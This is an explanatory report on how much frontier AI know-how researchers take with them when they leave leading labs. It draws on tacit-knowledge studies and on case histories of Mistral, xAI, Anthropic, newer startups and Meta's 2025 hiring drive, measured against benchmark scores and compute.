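# How much frontier AI capability travels in researchers' heads

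## What a new team needs, and what a person can carry

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies have trained one, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers sometimes join competitors or found startups. They leave behind the chips, data, software and trained models, but take what they have learned. It is an open question how much of a lab's ability to build a frontier model goes with them, and whether a team without such people could build one.

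How much capability researchers carry in their heads matters for policy because governments could restrict either hardware or people. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes sense if a would-be competitor lacks computing power. Governments could also restrict whom researchers work for, where they travel and what they discuss. Such rules assume that competitors lack know-how, and that know-how moves mainly when people do. Keeping researchers where they are would achieve very little if able newcomers could work out the methods within a few months, but if that would take years, hiring a few researchers might help a competitor as much as a shipment of chips.

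### The inputs to a frontier model

Writers on AI policy usually name three inputs to a model: compute, data and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, starts from the same three. The list needs more detail to show what someone changing jobs can take with them. "Algorithms" covers both software and ideas, and a lab also owns the finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. How much an employee leaving an American lab can take differs for each item.

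| Input | What it consists of | Can a leaver carry it? | May a leaver lawfully take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, data centres, electricity | No | No |
| Data | Text, images, human ratings and other training material | Only as files | Only what is public |
| Code | Software that prepares data and trains and runs the model | As files; the design partly in memory | No, unless the lab has released it |
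| Algorithmic insights | Techniques and design know-how | Often in memory | General and public knowledge, yes; trade secrets, no |
| Trained weights | The finished model's learned parameters | Only as files | No, unless the lab has released them |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Themselves | Yes; colleagues may choose to follow |

Employees sometimes take files when they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with a 2025 US indictment, in which prosecutors accused someone of uploading a technology firm's proprietary information and then leaving to start a company. An employee who copies nothing still leaves with memory and skill, and US law is much more permissive about those. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Civil proceedings* for trade secrets, a court may forbid actual or threatened misuse of a secret, but it may not stop a person from taking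 a new job. Any conditions it sets on that job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse "and not merely on the information the person knows". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, goes further. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids agreements not to work for a competitor, "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions.

Federal law protects a trade secret however its owner stores it, so an engineer who remembers a secret method and uses it for a new employer can be liable even without having copied a file. But it is hard to tell trade secrets apart from ordinary experience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that in many cases former employees may not even realise that something they know is proprietary.

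### Algorithmic insights

The RAND paper defines an algorithmic insight broadly, as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's performance, efficiency or ease of deployment. The definition covers both ideas and their practical implementation, including network design, the cleaning of training data, post-training (the further training that makes a raw model useful) and ways to run the finished model cheaply. It excludes compute, raw datasets and weights. It also excludes textbook knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

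Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties, all of which affect how much knowledge departing researchers take with them. Size and complexity matter because one person can remember all of a prompt format or tuning trick that fits into a few sentences, whereas a bespoke training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access determines how many potential leavers know the insight. Medium matters because the same training recipe can exist in code, in a design document and in its developers' memory at once, and a leaver who copies nothing takes only what they remember.

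Observability is how easily outsiders can spot an insight by using the product. If they can spot it, a new team may not need a departing researcher to learn it. People who used a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, could easily see the idea behind it, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Transferability is how much an insight still helps on other hardware and in other model families. Shelf life is how long an insight gives an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it, which can be anything from weeks to years.

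There seems to be no strong link between how important an insight is and how much information it contains. Participants in a RAND expert workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Insights can partly substitute for hardware. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. But an insight multiplies only what a team already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses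 people's preferences among a model's answers. A rival who had obtained the core technique before publication could have made every generation of its language models more usable, but it would still have needed chips, data and engineers to benefit from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the harm from losing any particular insight.

### Secrets, skills and teams

The phrase "in their heads" runs together at least three things that travel in different ways.

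A remembered secret is an unpublished fact or method that an employee can recall and could easily write down. The RAND paper describes a hypothetical company whose training team has found a recipe, a specific combination of techniques and settings, that reaches a given capability with substantially less compute than competitors use. In this example, the recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in compute savings. Someone who had studied it might need only an afternoon to write out its main points for a new employer.

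How many people could do so depends on how widely the lab shares information internally. In one version of the scenario, a researcher on the data team asks about the recipe, and a colleague posts all of it in a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. In a stricter version, she receives only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of training data. A lab can therefore limit what departing employees remember without restricting where they go, although the burden rises steeply as the rules tighten. The highest of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five security levels includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

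Much of a researcher's skill is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by practice or from others who have it. Suppose the model's prediction error jumps two weeks into a large training run and stays high. The cause might be a bad batch of data, updates that are too large, numbers rounded too coarsely or a faulty chip. There are standard remedies, such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update. But somebody has to judge which remedy fits, and whether to rewind the run or wait, while the run occupies thousands of expensive chips. Choosing which of fifty plausible small experiments to run with next month's compute takes similar judgement. A researcher who has overseen many runs will probably choose better, but may be unable to explain how.

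No single member holds all of a team's knowledge. In RAND's imaginary company, for example, the recipe's savings depend on the composition of the training data, so the people who know the recipe and the people who know the data need each other. A group that leaves together takes more of this knowledge than one person could, along with its members' habits of working with one another, so it may be worth more to a startup than the same number of strangers with equally good records.

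### Knowledge that people cannot tell, or have not told

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was a cyclist, who can keep her balance without being able to say how, or even while believing a wrong explanation. He argued that someone exercising a skill attends to the whole performance and only relies on its parts. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

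Polanyi thought that intellectual skills have the same structure. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. The engineer with the failing training run is in much the same position. Polanyi accepted that words can convey some of this knowledge. Studies of movement can identify some elements of a skill, and teachers do pass skills on, but he thought the pupil always has to supply an effort that cannot be put into instructions.

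Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied this by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost roughly £500 to £2,000, and the laser suited the study because it either worked or did not. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America, and traced who had learned from whom.

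Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included preprints and internal reports. Laboratories succeeded after visiting, phoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory whose laser already worked. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for some time. Respondents also twice described failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

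Contact did not guarantee success either, since even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. The Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives a simple example of what a visit could teach. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead to the top electrode too long, and the laser fails. Someone who has visited another laboratory builds an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close. Contact could also have shown people which details did not matter. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves it thought necessary, while another had filed them roughly to shape from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that not comparing notes wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

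This evidence has limits. He chose the field as an illustration, and wrote that it was probably unusually well suited to his thesis. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything, and noted that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more sophisticated version. Software also differs from lasers. Released code leaves out much less than a circuit diagram, which omits the length of a lead, though a paper without code is closer to the diagram.

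A later case comes with rough durations. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured extraordinarily slow decay of vibrations in sapphire crystals about twenty years before anyone in the West could repeat the result, according to Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, both times without success. He came back in 1999, and after another week of very long days the measurement worked. One of the Glasgow group then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had moved a second time, again inside a person. (The twenty years are a poor measure of the obstacle, because ties between Russian and Western science were weak for other reasons.)

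The Glasgow group picked up fairly mundane lessons. They learned to keep varying the set-up by tiny amounts for days before believing a result, to hang the crystal from a shorter thread, and to save time by making exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum. They also came to trust that the Russian result was real, which kept them going through months of failure. Much of this could have gone into a letter if either side had known it was worth writing down.

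Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls the first "relational". It is tacit "for no deep reason", perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or because the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and it can be made explicit, at least a bit at a time. The other two are harder to put into words. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle, and he thinks science could in principle spell it out. Collective knowledge comes from taking part in a society, and he sees no way to spell it out for the foreseeable future. His example is a baker's judgement of when a loaf is good enough. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes this last category, arguing that the evidence for it shows only people interacting. In any case, collective knowledge is different from team knowledge,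 which may be easy to explain but spread among many people.

Collins later judged that much of what the laser builders had to learn in person was relational, meaning it could have been put into words but hadn't been. Remembered secrets are relational by definition, and part of an expert's craft may be too, such as a rule of thumb that nobody has thought to ask about. Such knowledge can pass in a conversation or a memo without anyone changing jobs, so if much of what AI researchers know is relational, limits on where they may work would protect rather little. Those limits would protect more of the knowledge that is hard to put into words, because learners need the expert working beside them for weeks or months to acquire it.

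### What would count as an answer

The value of experience can be defined by comparing two hypothetical new teams with the same chips, data, money, number of able engineers and access to public information. Only one team includes people who have trained frontier models at a leading lab. The value of their experience is the difference in how long the two teams take to reach the frontier, or the extra compute the inexperienced team would need to reach it on the same date. "Reaching the frontier" needs a fixed meaning, such as being a set number of months behind the best model or holding a set rank on a stated index.

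More compute can very roughly make up for out-of-date methods. If better methods halve the compute required every eight months, a team whose methods are $m$ months out of date needs $2^{m/8}$ times as much compute for the same result. A lag of six months then requires about 1.7 times the compute, a lag of a year 2.8 times and a lag of two years 8 times. These figures give only a sense of scale. The trend ends in 2023, and a shortage of skill may not behave like a uniform lag in methods. For example, a team that cannot keep a large run stable may not be able to solve that problem with more chips.

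A fuller experiment would separate secrets from skill. One added team could receive a memo of a lab's secrets but none of its people. Another could hire a single veteran who left long enough ago for the secrets to be out of date. A third could hire an intact group of former colleagues.

No study directly measures how much frontier capability researchers carry to a new team. A frontier training run costs far too much to repeat as an experiment, and nobody assigns researchers to companies at random. Investors tend to give more money to alumni of leading labs, who can use it to buy chips, so experienced teams often have more compute too. It is also hard to find a team without alumni that hasn't drawn on other labs' work, because its members can read papers, download open-weight models (whose trained parameters are free for anyone to copy) or train their own model on the outputs of a stronger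 one (distillation). Companies keep their methods secret, failed teams leave little record, and the frontier advances while teams work.

That leaves indirect evidence, which errs in different directions. The record of startups founded by alumni probably overstates the value of experience, because backers picked the most promising people and paid for their chips. The rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek with few such alumni may understate it, to the extent that the company learned from other labs' papers and models. Statistics on many models can separate the effect of compute from a company's other strengths, but they have trouble separating the contributions of its people and its code. Attempts to rebuild published work test how much people can learn from writing alone, but usually far below frontier scale. Economists have tracked large numbers of scientists who moved, but mostly in other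 fields. Sociologists have studied nuclear weapons design, where states have had decades to lose know-how and to copy it.

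## Startups founded by researchers who left leading labs

Researchers who leave a lab to start a company have to rebuild the lab's software, data and models, so each startup is a rough natural experiment. If researchers carry much of a lab's capability in their heads, experienced founders should build good models quickly, and those who can afford enough chips should catch up with the labs they left.

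Six startups are especially useful cases. Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier, and the French company Mistral came fairly close. Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence are younger, and none of them is known to have reached the frontier.

The table compares them on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that Reflection's model Beam scored 30 in mid-October 2026 but only 18 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis launched later that month. All scores below are from version 5.0.1 in late November. The last column counts the entries on Artificial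 Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* that scored higher.

| Startup | Founded | Months to first language model | Best score | Entries scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | About 11 (research model), 26 (public release) | 65 | 0 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | March 2023 | 8 | 35 | 16 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 5 | 26 | 30 |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | 31 | 18 | 39 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | No public model after 29 | None | Not applicable |
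| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 17 | 31 | 20 |

### Mistral

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that changed how labs used their compute. The Chinchilla team found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion and used the same compute. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA, a family of models that took the same idea further. The LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters did better on most tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

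Investors gave Mistral AI €105 million in June 2023, when it had no product. At the end of September it released Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The company said the model took three months' work, during which it assembled a team, rebuilt its training software and designed a data pipeline from scratch.

Other groups' models of the same size from that year allow a crude comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, MPT-7B from the American company MosaicML and Falcon-7B from a research institute in Abu Dhabi both scored about 27%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 45%, and Mistral 7B scored 60%. Within months, a few people who had left Meta with no code or data had outscored their former colleagues' model of that size. Part of the gap may only reflect greater spending on training, since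 a small model keeps improving if its developer trains it for longer than Chinchilla's rule recommends, and Mistral never disclosed how much text it used.

The founders may have brought knowledge of how to prepare training data. The Mistral 7B paper describes two changes to the attention mechanism, both already published by other researchers. Its acknowledgments list the operators of a rented cluster and of an Italian supercomputer, and the maintainers of several free software packages. The paper gives almost no detail about the training data, which probably explains most of the improvement. Someone who had worked on LLaMA would know things about choosing and cleaning text that a reader of the LLaMA paper would not.

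"Mistral 7B" lists 18 authors. Four of them were also among the LLaMA paper's 14 authors, and two had worked on Chinchilla. Mistral had therefore hired part of a working group as well as some individual experts, and some of the group's shared knowledge moved with it.

Mistral 7B was a very good small model, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months earlier. In December 2023 Mistral released the larger Mixtral 8x7B, which by its own tests matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on most benchmarks. That put Mistral about a year behind OpenAI. It came closest to the frontier with Mistral Large, released in February 2024, ten months after the company's founding. Mistral reported a score of 81% on MMLU, against 86% for GPT-4, and described the model as second only to GPT-4 among those available through an API. By a loose standard, such as being among the five best developers,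 Mistral probably qualified as a frontier lab for a while, though Anthropic released the stronger Claude 3 a week after Mistral Large.

Mistral has since fallen far behind. Its Medium 3.5 model, which Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析* dates to April 2026, scores 5 on the current index. Large 4, which joined the index at the end of October, scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. That is a big improvement in half a year, even allowing for the difference in size class, but the best model scores 65.

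Limited compute is an obvious possible explanation. Mistral trained Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. By then, xAI had been running a cluster of 100,000 slightly older chips for over a year. Mistral had raised roughly €2.8 billion by September 2025 and had announced a data centre near Paris that would start with 18,000 newer chips, but the largest American labs were spending far more.

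Mistral's low rank on an index of raw ability is also partly a result of its strategy. It sells to European companies and governments that want models they can run themselves, and it deliberately makes many of its models small. But that choice was partly financial, since a company with 3,000 chips has good reasons to compete on something other than size.

### xAI

xAI makes a good comparison with Mistral because the two companies started within weeks of each other with founders from similar places. Elon Musk incorporated it in March 2023 and announced it in July with eleven co-founders, most of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November, after about two months of training. xAI's own tests placed Grok-1 above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4. At the end of 2023, then, the two startups were roughly level.

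xAI then raised far more money than Mistral. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December, while Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion in total by then. Between its two rounds, xAI built the Colossus cluster in Memphis, starting with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and then doubling the number. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) listed it alongside OpenAI and Google as a leader in frontier intelligence. xAI had taken 23 months and more than ten times Mistral's capital to reach the frontier.

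The two teams also differed in other ways. xAI aimed to build the best model in the world from the start, and Musk could recruit a larger and more varied group. Even so, a difference in know-how seems unlikely to explain why the two companies were level in late 2023 but far apart 15 months later, when one had at least thirty times as many chips.

xAI has since provided the reverse experiment, in which the people left while the code, data and weights stayed. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. Half of the twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026, the month SpaceX bought xAI. According to press reports, Musk was the only one remaining by the end of March. He wrote that month that the company was rebuilding from its foundations.

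SpaceXAI had slipped before its last founders left, and its models got much better after they had gone. In July, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put the new model 16 points above Grok 4.3 on the version of the index then in use. Grok 4.6 came out about a month later and scored 61. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic, and described the company as back at the frontier.

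The departures did not stop the company, which had a huge cluster and an existing body of code, from returning to the frontier within about five months. This does not show that the founders had stopped mattering. A slump could have driven some of them out, and those who left had already had up to three years to pass on what they knew to their colleagues. The company also had new help. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool.

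It did not stay there for long. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* page gives the company's latest model, Grok 4.7, 35 points on the current index, 30 behind the leader. The score is so low because the index was rescaled, and Grok 4.6 gets only 31 on the same version, but the company's rank has fallen too. Grok 4.7 is a modest improvement, and competitors have released new generations since August. The founders who left might have prevented this, but no public evidence shows that they would have.

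### Anthropic

In 2021 seven people, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Few people had more relevant experience. Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute and data), and Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's head of research.

By December 2021 they had published experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters. They finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it then. It came out in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, and was clearly weaker. Anthropic passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. That date fits the capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-4 led for about a year after its release, longer than any model since.

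Anthropic took about three years to reach the frontier, judging by public releases, but it may have been close much earlier. In mid-2022, the unreleased Claude probably had few equals apart from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training that August.

Anthropic needed less money than later startups, raising $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that backs several such startups, calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. Costs rose quickly after that. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's 2023 compute spending at $433 million. Before Claude 3 came out, Amazon had promised the company up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

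OpenAI published the GPT-3 and scaling papers in 2020, but few competitors acted on their central idea at scale in the following two years. The founders knew from experience that the approach worked and could persuade investors to fund it. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study gained similar confidence from their Russian visitor. Such confidence would help a new team much less today, because everyone now knows that large models work.

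### The startups of 2024 to 2026

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. She brought several senior OpenAI researchers with her, including John Schulman, who had led much of the work that turned raw models into ChatGPT. Five months later the company raised about $2 billion. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes this as the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history. The company's first product, released in October 2025, was Tinker, a tool that helps customers adapt other developers' open-weight models.

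The company soon began losing people. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz in a single week. Zoph and Metz were co-founders, and Schoenholz was on the founding team. At least two more researchers followed. Kahn and Goldman's reasons for the departures include better pay elsewhere, frustration about the product plan and possibly a shortage of chips.

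Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and it was then the best open-weight model from an American lab. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* page gives it a score of only 12 on version 5.0.1. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company openly said Inkling was not the strongest model available and that it was betting on customers who want to customise their AI.

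By late November, however, a successor called Inkling 2 Small had reached 31, above Mistral's best score and only four points below xAI's. The company that built it was less than two years old and had lost much of its founding team. The founders may have been more useful in setting the company up than in running it, but the scores are also consistent with the company improving faster had they stayed.

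Reflection AI had fewer famous researchers and started more slowly. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind in early 2024 and spent a year building coding agents. The company only set out to become an open frontier lab in October 2025, when it raised $2 billion. Its first model took 31 months, or 12 months counting from October 2025.

Reflection's training compute came online only in June 2026, in a SpaceX data centre, according to a profile by FutureSearch. Under the terms reported in Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection pays $150 million a month from July. Reflection's workforce grew from about 60 to 230 in less than a year. It published the weights of its model, Beam, on October 16.

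The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the compute. The model has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so the first stage of training took about

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

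operations. A common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, is about $2 \times 10^{25}$, or six times as many. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, using 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is about seven million chip-hours. Even at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, this stage would have used more compute than the first.

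Beam's results kept improving as Reflection added compute to the second stage, and the report describes no sign of a plateau, which suggests the team could have used more chips productively. Beam scores 18 on the current index. It trails the leading Chinese open-weight models on a common test of command-line work, and Reflection is competing on the number of tokens the model needs to finish a task (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection is already training a larger model, but the company may not stay independent long enough to release it. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, describes early talks that could end with Nvidia taking on Reflection's staff.

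Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because it has released no model and says almost nothing about its work, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to the frontier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to pursue a single product, a safe superintelligence. It has about 50 employees and has raised around $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. One co-founder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* could verify only two people there as former senior staff of the three biggest labs.

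### FutureSearch's forecasts

The same analysis forecasts when each startup will have its first frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, when the lab releases nothing, if credible reporting and experts consider it frontier-class.

| Startup | Median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile | Median forecast of compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
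| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |

These dates are very uncertain. FutureSearch's separate profile of Reflection gives June 2034 for the same milestone, nearly three years later than the comparison does. FutureSearch gives a 5% chance that a Reflection model will lead the open-weight ranking at any point before 2028. Its August forecast for Beam's release was slightly too late. The median was January 2027, and Beam came out in mid-October 2026, at the start of the 80% interval.

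The forecasts also depend on how fast the leading labs progress. FutureSearch's author expects one of the established labs to build superintelligence before any of these startups has a serious model, and notes that OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts. On that view, a startup could double its abilities every year and still miss the top five. The forecasts are best read as informed guesses about money, chips and competition, with little separate information about the value of experienced staff.

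### Speed and arrival

Researchers who leave to start companies tend to be unusually able and ambitious, and might have done well without working at a leading lab. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 research-led AI startups, many with founders from DeepMind, that have raised a total of $40 billion in about three years. None of the startups Radical describes leads the index, though some are not trying to build a general frontier model. Inflection and Adept, two older startups with excellent founders, gave up in 2024 when Microsoft and Amazon hired most of their staff.

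Experienced teams also tend to have more compute. Comparing Mistral with xAI partly separates the effects of experience and compute, because both had veterans but only xAI had a very large cluster. There is no equally good comparison of two startups with similar clusters where only one had veterans.

Competing at the frontier has also become more expensive. Reflection pays $450 million a quarter for its main cluster, slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2023, when it was about to pass GPT-4. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, more than twenty times Reflection's rate. The same team with the same budget would have been much closer to the frontier three years ago.

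Public knowledge has improved over the same period, so experience is less of an advantage. In 2023 Mistral's founders knew how to prepare data for a small model when few outsiders did. A new team in 2026 can read technical reports like Beam's, which describes its data preparation, training settings and reinforcement learning in detail. K2 Horizon, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, has the same score as Beam.

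Building a good model quickly and reaching the frontier seem to depend on different inputs. Experience looks most valuable for speed. Mistral had a competitive model five months after its founding, with modest funding, and xAI had one after eight months. Experience was not enough by itself, since Thinking Machines took 17 months with at least as distinguished a team, though it built another product first and was attempting a far larger model.

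Reaching the frontier seems to depend more on compute and the capital to buy it than on talent. xAI reached it after building one of the world's largest computing clusters, and Anthropic publicly overtook GPT-4 once it was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Mistral, with similar talent and far fewer chips, did not stay close. These examples are consistent with the statistical evidence on compute's share of model performance, which later sections cover.

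This suggests that a government could delay a competitor's first good model by some months by keeping veterans away from it, and perhaps by a year or more if the competitor had to learn to run large training jobs on its own. It is less clear whether this would keep a competitor with plenty of chips from reaching the frontier. Every startup here had veterans, so none shows how far a well-equipped team could get without them.

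## Established companies that hired researchers from leading labs

An established technology company that hires researchers from a leading lab already has money, chips and data, as well as earlier models to compare the new ones with. If its models improve sharply after the hires while its hardware changes little, the researchers are a more likely explanation. A startup's results are harder to attribute because its founders have to find money, chips and data while they put their experience to use.

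Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips and a long record of releasing models. After falling behind in early 2025, it hired dozens of researchers from competitors within a few months. Microsoft had hired most of one startup's staff a year earlier. The Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent each gave a well-known researcher from an American lab a senior role in model development.

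### Meta before the hires

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Reviewers widely panned them, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that some of its published benchmark scores came from specially tuned versions that it never released. Critics also alleged that benchmark answers were in the training data, which a Meta executive denied.

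A shortage of chips probably wasn't the main problem. Meta was training a much larger model, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, and planned to use more than 30 trillion tokens. That comes to about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at six operations per active parameter per token, which is more than twice the common estimate for GPT-4. Meta never released Behemoth. Maverick, which was trained partly on Behemoth's outputs, took only about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations of its own, fewer than the first stage of training for Reflection's Beam. So Meta had the computing power for a very large training run but could not turn it into a competitive model. That suggests a lack of know-how, although poor management could have had the same effect.

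In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then recruited for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with pay packages reportedly worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. By August they had reportedly hired more than 50 people, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the unit's chief scientist. Trapit Bansal had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Jack Rae had worked on the pretraining of Google's Gemini. Together, the recruits had experience with most stages of building a frontier model, at more than one lab.

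### Muse Spark and its successors

The new unit released its first language model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software, with changes to model design, optimisation and data selection. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that Meta had delayed the model earlier in the year because it fell short of competitors' models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing.

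Muse Spark scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. It came fourth, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both on 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 53. Artificial Analysis (2026) concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long tasks that require a model to act by itself. But Meta called it small by design and was already developing larger models.

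Meta then released a new model every month or two from July. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times during this period. The first Muse Spark, for example, scored 52 in April but 43 on the version in use in July. The table therefore groups the scores by approximate version. Only scores in the same group are comparable, and the summer scores are only roughly comparable with each other.

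| Model | Released | Score | Index version | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 18 | April 2026 | 39 points behind the leader |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | April 2026 | Fourth, 5 points behind |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51 | Summer 2026 | 9 points behind |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 54 | Summer 2026 | 7 points behind |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 62 | Summer 2026 | Third |
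| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | 44 | Version 5 | 21 points behind in November |

Muse Spark 1.1 scored nine points below Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) showed Meta tied with SpaceXAI for third among American labs. Meta's best result came in September, when Muse Spark 1.3 trailed only two models, both from Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). That result was for the model's highest setting, which only Meta's partners could use at first. If reaching the frontier means having a top-five model, Meta reached it within ten months of its first big hires and was still there five months later.

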